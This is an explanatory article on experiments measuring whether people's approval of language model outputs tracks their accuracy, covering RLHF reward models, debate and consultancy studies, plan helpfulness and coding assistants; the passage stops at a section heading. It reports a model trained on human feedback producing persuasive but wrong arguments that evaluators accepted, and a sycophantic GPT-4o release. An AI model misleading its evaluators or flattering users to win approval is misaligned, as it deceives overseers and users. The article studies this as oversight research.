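# Human studies comparing approval of language model outputs with reader accuracy

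## How can people approve of an answer and still be wrong?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that generates text in response to a prompt. Developers train these models, and users rank them, largely on approval, which is a person's favourable verdict on an output. People give that verdict by choosing between two answers, rating an answer, or judging it correct. Approval is fairly easy to collect, and for many requests there is no obvious alternative. But people usually read an answer to learn or decide something, so a smaller body of experiments with human participants also records whether readers end up right. These experiments show that approval and accuracy can differ.

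Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a long passage and three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They also showed them a language model's choice and its argument for that choice. One question was whether the Belphins are robots or an alien race. The correct answer was robots, but the model's output favoured the alien race and quoted a Belphin from the passage, "We come from beyond the stars." An evaluator wrote that the argument "seems accurate".

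A Belphin does speak the quoted line in Smith's *The Blue Tower* (1958), the science-fiction story behind the question. But the Belphins that people meet in the street are machines that a single alien runs from a tower, and when the hero strikes one, it breaks apart into springs and gears. A reader who checked the quotation against the story would have found it and might well have become more confident in the wrong answer.

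Before its training on human feedback, the same model also picked the alien race. It based its argument on a line in which the hero insists that he is happy, and an evaluator objected that this did nothing to show the Belphins were not robots. A reader who rejects the alien race for that reason is left with only the correct answer, so this weak argument was less likely to mislead than the one the model gave after training.

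This example shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training causes it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training run had cut the stories so short that most questions could not be answered from the remaining text.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers first wrote examples of good responses, which GPT-3 learned to imitate, and then ranked four to nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt from best to worst.

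A ranking can be split into pairs, so ranking four outputs yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. Each comparison is an approval-based label, which records that a person preferred one output to another. Developers favour comparisons over marks out of ten because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, people often find comparisons easier and make them more reliably.

The next step is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict these preferences. It assigns every output a single number, r. The usual formula, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the Bradley-Terry model of preference, turns the gap between two such numbers into a probability:

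P(a person prefers output 1 to output 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of zero in scores predicts an even split. A gap of one in the first output's favor predicts that people choose it about 73% of the time, and a gap of two predicts about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten to every score would not change its predictions, so no particular score separates right answers from wrong ones. Truth affects the reward only to the extent that it affects what labellers prefer. If a labeller compares two false answers, the one they prefer still gets the higher score.

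In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from its starting point, because a model trained heavily to raise its score can produce outputs that the reward model overrates. Some newer methods have no separate reward model but, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out, still learn from human preferences, so any problems with the labels remain.

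Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that evaluators take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and approve of flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long. If labellers favour an answer because it quotes a source, the reward model can learn to reward quoting even when the quotation is irrelevant to the question, without anyone intending it.

Approval does carry some information about truth. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to consider truthfulness, although helpfulness took priority during training. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the InstructGPT models' outputs also contained made-up information less often, in 21% of cases compared with 41% for GPT-3. Neither result measures what readers believed after reading the outputs.

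Developers use approval alongside other measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several considerations behind its reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The balance among them affects how a model behaves. In April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o whose training had included an extra signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users who tested it before release had seemed to like it, but its answers were noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

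### Output correctness, approval and reader accuracy

In the Belphin question, the output was wrong, the evaluator approved of it, and the evaluator therefore held a false belief about the story. These are three separate facts, and each has its own measure.

*Output correctness* is whether the output is right, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Researchers score it against a gold label, an answer they treat as true. For the reading questions, the gold label came from three to five people who worked without a time limit; for a computer program, it can come from a set of tests. *Approval* is the reader's favourable verdict. *Reader accuracy* is how often people answer or choose correctly after reading an output. The reward model's score is a prediction of approval.

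Reader accuracy does not always follow output correctness. The reader who saw through the weak argument about the Belphins could reach the truth from a wrong output. A reader can also reach a wrong conclusion after an error-free output, most simply by refusing to believe it.

A reader can also be misled by an answer that contains only true statements. Suppose a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution asks an assistant about a particular set. The assistant truthfully replies that the picture is excellent, the reviews are good and the price has just fallen, but doesn't mention that the set has 4K resolution, and the shopper buys it. A fact-checker who checked each sentence of the reply would find no errors. Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression *paltering*. *JANUS* (2026), a study of distortion in language model outputs, draws on this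 research and on findings that the order of arguments, or the choice between two equivalent descriptions, can change people's judgements.

### The arithmetic of yes-or-no verdicts

When readers simply accept or reject each output, three numbers determine both approval and reader accuracy. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct. Let t be the share of correct outputs that readers accept, and f the share of wrong outputs that they accept. This last number is the false acceptance rate, which papers often call the false positive rate. Readers approve of an output either because it is correct and they accept it, or because it is wrong and they accept it anyway:

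approval = ct + (1 − c)f

They are accurate when they accept a correct output or reject a wrong one:

reader accuracy = ct + (1 − c)(1 − f)

Approval and accuracy both rise when readers accept a correct answer, but accepting a wrong answer raises approval and lowers accuracy.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right. Readers accept 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After training on human feedback, the model answers the same questions and still gets 50 right, but readers now accept 45 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones.

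| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 30 | 15 |
| Approval | 60% | 80% |
| Reader accuracy | 70% | 60% |

Approval has risen by 20 percentage points and reader accuracy has fallen by 10, though the model's ability at the task has not changed. A developer who measured only approval would report a large improvement.

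The table also shows that readers accept five more right answers after training, which raises their accuracy, and 15 more wrong ones, which lowers it. Both changes raise approval. If the number of right answers stays the same, accuracy falls whenever the extra wrong acceptances outnumber the extra right ones. If the training had only made right answers more convincing, approval and accuracy would have risen by the same amount.

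Readers can become more accurate overall even as their false acceptance rate rises, if the model also improves. If the model gets 80 of 100 answers right and readers keep their acceptance rates from after training (90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones), they accept 72 right answers and reject six wrong ones. Their accuracy is then 78%, higher than before training. They are still more likely to accept any given wrong answer than they were then, but they see far fewer wrong answers.

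Readers' accuracy is hard to infer from their approval rate alone. If 50 of 100 answers are right, perfectly accurate readers would approve of exactly 50. Readers who approve of 80 could be accepting all 50 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 70%, or all 50 wrong answers and only 30 right ones, for an accuracy of 30%.

Medical statisticians have dealt with the same problem for decades. A screening test misses some patients and flags some healthy people, so the share of people who test positive is not the share who have the disease. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, explain how to recover the second figure from the first when the test's error rates are known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same correction where a language model judges the outputs in place of a person.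 In the notation used here it reads:

c = (approval − f) / (t − f)

Before training, the estimate is (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4), or 50%. After training, it is (0.8 − 0.7) / (0.9 − 0.7), also 50%. So approval can yield a sound estimate of correctness, provided someone has checked a sample of verdicts against gold labels to find t and f.

That sample has to be fresh, because the correction works only while readers make errors at the same rate, and training on approval may change that rate. Suppose the developer measured t and f before training and did not measure them again. Putting the new approval rate into the formula with the old values gives (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4), or 100%. The developer would conclude that every answer was right, when half of them were wrong.

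### Preferences, satisfaction and open-ended tasks

These formulas depend on a close match between a reader's verdict on the model's answer and the reader's own answer to the question that researchers score. The match is good in the Belphin case because Wen and colleagues cut the original four options to two, so rejecting one meant choosing the other. With four options, a reader could rightly reject the alien race and still choose another wrong answer. Readers could also say they were not sure, which the researchers counted as disagreement with the model. A reader who is unsure about a wrong answer avoids accepting it but has not found the right one. The match is weaker for computer programs, because someone who correctly rejects a faulty program still has no working program.

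The formulas do not apply to preferences, because a choice between two answers does not give a value for t or f. A labeller who prefers one answer has not said whether either is acceptable, and both may be right or both wrong. The 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is therefore compatible with almost any level of reader accuracy.

People can also be satisfied with an assistant's advice and still make a poor choice. In a simulated shopping task in *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded each customer's satisfaction with the assistant on a scale from one to five and scored the purchase separately. A product that lacked the feature the customer needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 for a suitable television when another suitable one was on sale for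 $400 would score 0.8. Because satisfaction did not affect the purchase score, a customer could be delighted with the advice and still buy a television without the feature they needed. A customer could also give a poor rating after hearing that nothing in the shop was suitable, and sensibly buy nothing.

Some requests have no single right answer. In the data that Ouyang and colleagues used to train their reward model, nearly 46% of the prompts asked the model to generate text and another 11% asked for ideas, while question answering and classification made up about 18%. Nobody can mark a short story as correct, and readers of a summary may misunderstand the original even if every sentence in the summary is accurate. Researchers can find out what readers of a summary understood, but only by asking them. One question collects the reader's opinion of the summary, and another, with its own gold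 label, tests what the reader now believes about its subject.

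## How do experiments measure approval and reader accuracy separately?

Researchers can get both measures from a single reply by asking someone whether an output is right and checking the answer against a gold label. They can also collect the two at different times, for instance by asking which of two outputs a person prefers, then measuring how well the person does with one of them. Most published experiments use one of five designs, each of which leaves something out.

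### Judging whether an answer is right

The Belphin experiment scored each verdict against a gold label. Wen and colleagues recorded each verdict as the evaluator's confidence that the model's output was correct (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. In a second task, the output was a computer program, and evaluators had ten minutes, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

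With enough verdicts, researchers can calculate t, the share of right outputs that people accept, and f, the share of wrong outputs that they accept. A model may get different questions wrong after training, and errors on the new questions may be harder to spot, so Wen and colleagues compared f only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The design is the most direct test of whether approval follows correctness, but it shows less about how the output affected the reader, who had the passage and might have reached the same answer without help.

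In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid a science-fiction story from the judge. Experts who had read the story argued about a question on it, and the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. In consultancy, a single expert defended one of two answers, chosen at random. In debate, two experts defended opposing answers. The judge stated how likely each answer was before reading any arguments and again after every round. Most of the experts were people, many from a university debating team. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used only language models as experts.

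Since the stories are fiction and the judge cannot read them, nearly everything the judge learns about them comes from the experts. Approval is how often judges choose the answer that an expert defended. In consultancy, approval can rise while accuracy falls, as in the arithmetic for yes-or-no verdicts. In debate, every verdict for one expert is a verdict against the other, so total approval cannot rise, and accuracy depends only on which expert wins. This control also means that the judge can check only the quotations, so the results are a poor guide to how accurate readers are when they can open the document themselves.

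### Testing what people understood or managed to do

Researchers studying summaries test what readers understood. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a human-written summary for lay readers, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results while they could still see the summary. They rated the summary from one to five for simplicity and coherence, then wrote down what they remembered after it was removed from the screen. Finally, they saw the summary beside the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was.

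The same people rate and are tested on the same text, and the multiple-choice questions were identical for every version, so researchers can see whether people learn most from the versions they rate as clear. However, a low score can result from a confusing summary or from a clear one that leaves out the method that one of the questions asks about. Guo and colleagues scored the memory test by counting the words that a participant's answer shared with the summary, so someone who explained the findings in their own words could score lower than someone who repeated phrases without understanding them. Participants also took no test before reading, so the scores include whatever they already knew.

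If the output is advice on how to do something, researchers can have people try it. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested plans for answering 300 multi-step mathematics and trivia questions with 126 users. Language models wrote two plans for each question, and a user picked the one they expected to help more or called it a tie. The software then assigned one of the two at random, regardless of the user's choice, and showed its steps one at a time. The user had three minutes to find the answer, with a calculator or a web search. The researchers recorded whether the first attempt was right and how long it took.

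Random assignment gives many people the plan they did not pick, so the experiment can fairly compare how people do with each plan, whichever one they preferred. Different people tested the two plans, because anyone who had used one would already know the answer. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for differences in skill using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Asking for a preference might have changed how people worked, but users who skipped the comparison did about as well. The preference is a prediction that people make from reading the plans, much like a labeller's choice in RLHF, so the experiment does not show whether using a plan would have changed their minds.

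In a human version of their shopping task, Liang and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate the same advice twice. Each participant saw a list of products whose features were hidden and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask a chatbot about that feature or about the price, and the chatbot answered with replies the researchers had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating, called a hindsight rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

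If the first rating is high and the second is low, the advice pleased the buyer but led to a purchase they regretted. As in the simulated version, the researchers scored the purchase separately. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before giving their hindsight rating, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly put off a suitable television didn't know what they had missed. The participants also spent none of their own money and never had to use the television they chose.

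### Measuring beliefs before and after

All of these designs are more informative when researchers also record what people believed at the start. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. It recorded each person's judgement of a factual claim, and their confidence in it, before and after a debate or a consultancy, and compared the judgements with the facts.

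Researchers need each reader's answers from before and after reading an output to tell how many people it corrected and how many it misled. Suppose 60 of 100 readers are right about a claim beforehand and 70 are right afterwards. The output may have corrected ten people and misled nobody, or it may have corrected 30 and misled 20 who had been right. However, asking readers for their opinion first may make them slower to give it up, because they have just committed to it.

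### Controls

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without an unaided baseline. With two options, random guessing gives 50%, but people can sometimes do better from the wording of the question alone. Khan and colleagues gave judges 24 questions without any arguments, and the judges got 60% right. Judges who got 60% right after reading a model's arguments would have gained nothing from them. However, the main test used a different set of 47 questions, so part of any difference in accuracy could come from one set being harder. The baseline in the plans experiment is even weaker because it consists of users who chose to write their own plan, and they may well have been more confident or more able than the rest.

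Researchers also control how often the output is wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who believes everything it produces will be right 90% of the time. In consultancy experiments, the expert defends the wrong answer half the time, so a reader who always believes the expert will be right only 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues drew the side at random for each judgement instead of giving every judge an exact half, because with an exact half, a judge who had agreed with the first few consultants would have had reason to doubt the next ones. They then calculated accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants and averaged the two, so an uneven draw did not affect the result.

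The even split makes errors far more common than they are with a good model on ordinary questions. Suppose readers accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. They will be 75% accurate with an even split, but 87% accurate if the model is right nine times in ten. The second figure assumes that readers stay equally watchful when they meet fewer errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse may make it a worse adviser than if it chose its own answer. This can make debate look better by comparison.

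People remember what they have read, so Wen and colleagues never showed an evaluator the same question twice. Michael and colleagues were stricter and let each person judge only one question about each story, because arguments over one question can reveal the answer to another.

Blinding keeps people from judging an output by its origin. Wen and colleagues did not tell evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after training, and Guo and colleagues did not reveal who or what had written a summary. Writing time could also give a clue. In the human debates, the expert defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so the judge saw the latest arguments only after both experts had finished.

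Time limits make the task more like the work of a busy labeller or user, but they also make the result depend on the limit. The evaluators of the reading questions used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, so they might have caught more errors with ten minutes. Michael and colleagues instead deducted a small amount from the judge's score for each extra round, with no fixed limit, so the judge decided whether more argument was worth the deduction.

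Payment can encourage participants to try. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Guo and colleagues paid a flat $1 for each summary and abstract, so a participant who hurried earned more per hour than one who read carefully. Khan and colleagues paid $35 an hour, which removes the reason to hurry but doesn't reward accuracy.

### Scoring confidence

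Two readers who make the same mistake may hold it with very different conviction, and the more confident one is more likely to act on it. The Brier score takes this into account. A reader states the probability that their answer is right, and the outcome counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A person who is 90% confident scores 0.81 if wrong and 0.01 if right, while one who is 60% confident scores 0.36 if wrong and 0.16 if right. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether right or wrong.

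The score also gives people a reason to be honest. If a reader's real chance of being right is p and they report q, their expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reader's report affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. A reader with a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 50% and 0.30 if they claim to be certain. A scoring rule is called *proper* if honest reports get the best expected score. Michael and colleagues used another proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer. It penalizes extreme overconfidence much more heavily, and a judge who was completely certain of a wrong answer would lose an unlimited number of points.

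A bonus scheme that is not a proper scoring rule can pay people to misstate their confidence. The table below shows how Wen and colleagues paid evaluators for the programming task. The last column gives the expected payment for someone who thinks their verdict has a 60% chance of being right.

| Confidence in the verdict | Paid if right | Paid if wrong | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5.80 |
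| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3.20 |
| 50% | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |

This evaluator would earn most by claiming to be certain despite having serious doubts, as would anyone whose verdict is at least as likely to be right as wrong. Some evaluators still reported 75%, so not everyone chose the answer that paid most. The researchers had designed the scheme to discourage answers of 50%, and they warned readers against treating the reported confidence as a true probability. The verdicts are more trustworthy than the reported confidence, because evaluators earned more by choosing whichever verdict they thought more likely.

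Even a proper scoring rule works only if people understand it. Khan and colleagues showed judges a score based on squared errors during training, and many judges concluded that they should always give the maximum confidence. The researchers then removed the score, asked for well-calibrated answers and had the judges practise with a calibration game for an hour or two.

### How noise can look like divergence

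Approval can also seem to disagree with accuracy because researchers have measured accuracy too roughly. Balepur and colleagues collected 4,388 attempts at following 600 plans, or about seven per plan. Suppose 60% of people would succeed with one plan and 75% with another, and seven people try each. The better plan will have more successes 63% of the time, the same number 19% of the time, and fewer 18% of the time. If ties count as half a win, it wins only about 72% of the time.

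Users who always preferred the better plan would match the measured winner in about 72% of such pairs, so a researcher who expected 100% would conclude that they were often wrong. If users preferred the better plan 80% of the time, the match would fall to about 63%, which looks only a little better than chance. The match is also lower when the plans are closer in quality. With true success rates of 60% and 65%, even perfect preferences would match the measured winner only about 58% of the time. These figures leave out the information that Balepur and colleagues gained from completion times and from adjusting for skill, so they illustrate the size of the problem but do not correct the study's results.

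Noise can also make equally helpful plans appear to differ, and sorting plans by their results guarantees a gap. The researchers sorted the plans in each pair into better and worse performers, and took the difference between the two groups as a sign that some plans were more helpful. If both plans in every pair had a true success rate of 60%, seven attempts at each would still leave the "better" plans ahead by about 20 percentage points on average.

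More attempts per plan would help. With 30 people on each plan, the plan with a 75% success rate would beat the one with 60% about nine times in ten. Researchers can also pool attempts across pairs instead of naming a winner for each pair, then compare the attempts in which users happened to receive the plan they preferred with those in which they received the other one. With 1,000 independent attempts on each side, a true gap of 15 points would have a standard error of only about two points. Balepur and colleagues also made this comparison, and its result is much harder to dismiss as noise.

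### Gold labels, paid readers and hidden texts

A gold label can be wrong, and some ways of choosing questions make this more likely. To get hard questions, Balepur and colleagues kept ones that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. Many of these turned out to be ambiguous or to have the wrong gold label, so the researchers went through the whole set twice to repair them. Without those repairs, the experiment would have counted some people's correct answers as mistakes. Khan and colleagues instead kept only questions that every annotator without a time limit had answered correctly, and that fewer than half of the annotators with only 45 seconds to look at the story had answered correctly. Those labels are probably very reliable, but a quick look at the story tends to mislead people on these questions, so their error rates will be higher than on the questions they usually ask.

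Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues (in their reading task) all drew their material from QuALITY, a collection of reading questions. Wen and colleagues also trained their model on arguments from Michael and colleagues' study, and one of their reward models on judgements from Khan and colleagues' study. Agreement among the three studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated experiments would be.

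Paid participants differ from ordinary users in ways that could push the results in either direction. They answer questions they did not ask and have little at stake, but they may also be more alert to errors because finding them is the job. Some are careless. Guo and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and only 34% of the complete responses passed their strictest checks. However, one check kept only the middle half of completion times, so it discarded about half of the responses by design. Careless answers tend to make differences between outputs harder to detect, so finding no difference in ratings is weaker evidence than finding one. A large number of judgements can also come from few people, as in the main test by Khan and colleagues, where 21 judges answering 47 questions produced 953 judgements.

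Hiding a text from the judge creates a clean but unusual gap in knowledge, because an honest expert can often close it by quoting the right sentence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes debate's success in these experiments to how it reveals such evidence. Khan and colleagues expected the method to fail without verified quotations, since an expert could then invent a different story. They also acknowledged that future models may differ from their judges in reasoning ability as well as in access to information. For example, a patient who asks a model about a scan may have the full report and still be unable to tell whether the model has read it correctly.

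## Do people prefer the help that helps them?

When a labeller picks one of two answers, usually nobody then uses either of them. But in their experiment on plans, Balepur and colleagues had users choose between two plans and then follow one of them, assigned at random. Half of the 300 questions were school maths problems and half were trivia questions that require several facts. A plan listed what to work out at each step but gave none of the results. Users made 5,584 comparisons.

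If people can tell what will help them, the plan most of them choose should usually be the one that gets people to the right answer more often and faster. To check this, the researchers first had to decide which plan in each pair was more helpful.

### Separating the plan from the person

The simplest measure is the share of people who succeed with each plan. But only a handful of people followed any one plan, and by chance a poor plan may go to several strong problem-solvers. Item response theory, which Balepur and colleagues used to adjust for this, estimates people's skill and the difficulty of their tasks from the same set of results. Its formula for the chance that a user answers correctly is

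P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of answering that question with that plan, and γ controls how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between skill and difficulty. The curve has the same shape as the one that reward models use for preferences. A user whose skill equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

Suppose γ is 1. A strong user with a skill of 1 follows plan A, which has a difficulty of 0, and an average user with a skill of 0 follows plan B, which has a difficulty of −1. Both have a 73% chance of success, but plan B is more helpful, because the average user would succeed only 50% of the time with plan A. The raw results would not show this difference. The method uses the strong user's good results on other questions to adjust for skill, and so rates plan B higher.

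Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so any difference in β comes from the plans. The researchers fitted a similar formula to the time people took, using only correct answers, because a person who spends a long time on a wrong answer may be confused or persistent. The main result was the same when they used plain averages, accuracy alone or time alone.

### What users and reward models chose

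Most users preferred the more helpful plan on 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 50%. Most users preferred the less helpful plan on 129 of the 300 questions. These figures imply that most preferred the more helpful plan on 152 questions and that users split evenly on 19.

With 150 questions in each subject, chance alone could move these percentages by about eight points either way. The figures are therefore consistent with people's preferences being unrelated to helpfulness, and also with people preferring the more helpful option about 60% of the time.

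The researchers also scored the plans with six existing reward models. The table shows how often each model scored the plan that users preferred higher, and how often it scored the plan that helped them higher.

| Reward model | Maths: preferred plan | Maths: helpful plan | Trivia: preferred plan | Trivia: helpful plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 60.0% | 56.0% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| GRM | 53.3% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 51.3% |
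| Skywork | 66.7% | 51.3% | 66.3% | 53.3% |
| Nemotron | 54.0% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 50.7% |
| InternLM2 | 57.3% | 57.3% | 61.0% | 52.7% |
| ArmoRM | 56.7% | 56.7% | 59.7% | 52.0% |

Balepur and colleagues conclude that reward models predict what people prefer better than what helps them. The trivia results support this, since all six models were better at predicting preference, by 8 to 14 points. But in maths, only QRM and Skywork were better at predicting preference, while GRM and Nemotron were slightly better at predicting helpfulness. The six models also agree with one another on most pairs, often more than 80% of the time, so they are not six independent tests.

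Other predictors did little better. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which plan would help a person more, it was right 58.7% of the time in maths and 56.3% in trivia. They also had GPT-4o follow the plans itself, with a calculator and a search tool. The plan that worked better for GPT-4o also worked better for people 57.3% of the time in maths and 62.7% in trivia, and no other predictor beat 62.7%.

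### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the measured winner is sometimes the worse plan. The paper's summary gives slightly higher averages, about nine attempts in maths and eight in trivia. Balepur and colleagues report that five runs of their statistical fitting gave the same winner in every pair. But all five runs used the same attempts, so this doesn't show that a new group of users would produce the same winners.

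A rough correction is possible. Let m be the chance that the measured winner really is the better plan, and a the chance that users prefer the better plan. Users match the measured winner when they and the measurement are both right or both wrong:

observed match = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

The value of m depends on how much the plans really differ. The next table gives the value of a for the two cases from the earlier illustration, with seven attempts per plan.

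| True success rates of the two plans | m | a in maths | a in trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 75% | 72% | 55% | 63% |
| 60% and 65% | 58% | 63% | 85% |

If the plans differ by 15 points, users were poor judges, but if they differ by only five, users may have been quite good judges of trivia plans, and most of the apparent disagreement there would be noise. These corrected figures are very uncertain, because the correction also magnifies the sampling error, and they don't use the completion times. But they show that 52.0% and 55.7% can't be taken at face value as measures of people's judgement.

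Good judgement also helps less when the plans are nearly equal. Users who get the plan they prefer should succeed more often than those who get the other one, by (2a − 1) times the difference between the plans. In both rows of the table, this is about four percentage points for trivia and about one for maths. So whichever case is closer to the truth, getting the preferred plan would not have helped people much.

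The researchers compared users' accuracy and speed with plans they had personally chosen and with plans they had rejected. This tested whether individual users knew what suited them, even if the majority may misjudge what helps most people. If they did, they should have done noticeably better with their own choice, but accuracy and speed were about the same.

Pooling the attempts also makes this comparison less sensitive to noise. An unlucky attempt is as likely to involve a preferred plan as a rejected one, so noise only makes the estimate less precise. In the agreement figures, noise pulls the result towards 50%, which looks like poor judgement.

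The experiment could still have missed a small benefit. If each side had 600 attempts in a subject and 85% of them succeeded, chance could move the difference by about four points. The published version of the Balepur and colleagues paper also shows users' running accuracy at roughly 80% to 88%, so a better plan had limited room to raise it. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from getting the preferred plan on questions like these. It is weaker evidence that people's preferences contain no useful information, and it doesn't show whether they would choose better or worse on harder tasks.

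### Why an appealing plan can fail

To find out what attracted users, the researchers measured five simple features of each plan: the number of steps, their length, how many words the plan shared with the question, the variety of its vocabulary, and its readability. Together, these explained about 12% of the variation in users' preferences in maths and 14% in trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and about 5% in trivia. They explained much more of the variation in the preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models, at 37% and 58%.

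In both subjects, users favoured plans with fewer and shorter steps. In maths they also favoured repetitive wording, which may look orderly, but neither brevity nor repetition predicted whether a plan helped. In trivia they also favoured plans that reused the question's words. This reuse did not predict helpfulness, but shorter plans did help people. Some of the difference between the features that predicted preference and those that predicted helpfulness may come from noise, since no feature of a plan can predict which users will happen to make mistakes.

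One question from the study is about a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-point shots. How many three-point shots does she average per game?

Most users preferred a plan that starts with the totals for all 15 games. Of the 345 points, 60 came from free throws and 150 from two-point shots, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-point shots. Dividing by 15 gives three per game. The other plan starts by dividing 345 by 15, which gives 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point shots leaves nine points, or three three-point shots.

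Everyone who followed the second plan got the right answer on the first attempt, compared with 30% of those who followed the first. The first plan involves larger numbers, and users can easily forget to turn points into shots before dividing by the number of games. The paper's own working skips this step and gives the result of the subtraction as 45. Balepur and colleagues suggest that users liked the first plan because adding up before dividing is familiar advice.

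Some flaws in a plan are hard to see until someone tries it. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, users preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one to find his "major films". Five people who followed the preferred plan searched for that phrase, and the search tool led them to *John Carter*, a flop. The preferred plan had a success rate of 67%, while the other had 100%.

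The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts, by users and by GPT-4o, at following some of the least helpful plans. Most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. One user had to multiply a price by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six letters instead of seven. A developer who checked only whether the plans were correct would have missed most of these problems.

### Programmers and code suggestions

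In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without help, and the rest had one of seven language models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. A task counted as complete when the program passed hidden tests. The researchers measured approval by how often people accepted suggestions, how often they copied code from the chat, and how they rated the model's helpfulness out of ten at the end.

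The table's time and rating columns combine the autocomplete and chat versions of each model. People without help took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in seconds per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

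Programmers liked GPT-3.5 best and saved the most time with it. But they liked the larger version of CodeLlama less than the smaller one, even though they worked faster with it. Several of these differences, including the 64-second saving and the gap between 9% and 5%, could plausibly be chance.

The clearest evidence comes from the chat window, where people who used the larger CodeLlama finished tasks about 23% faster than those who used the smaller one (95% interval 3% to 39%), but copied its code about as often. Approval, as measured by copying, stayed about the same despite a real improvement. This is a weaker finding than the paper's claim that preferences do not correlate with performance.

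Users gave sensible reasons for disliking the larger model. Its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models', and some of its autocomplete suggestions were irrelevant or in the wrong programming language. Even someone who finishes sooner with the model can fairly rate it low for slow replies, but that rating is misleading when a model developer treats it as a measure of how much work people get done.

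Mozannar and colleagues also tracked whether accepted suggestions were still in the program up to a minute later. Suggestions from the larger CodeLlama survived more often than those from the smaller one, in line with the time savings. How often programmers kept suggestions was therefore a better guide to performance than how often they first accepted them. But none of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, so the experiment is mainly about speed.

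### Memory aids that students liked

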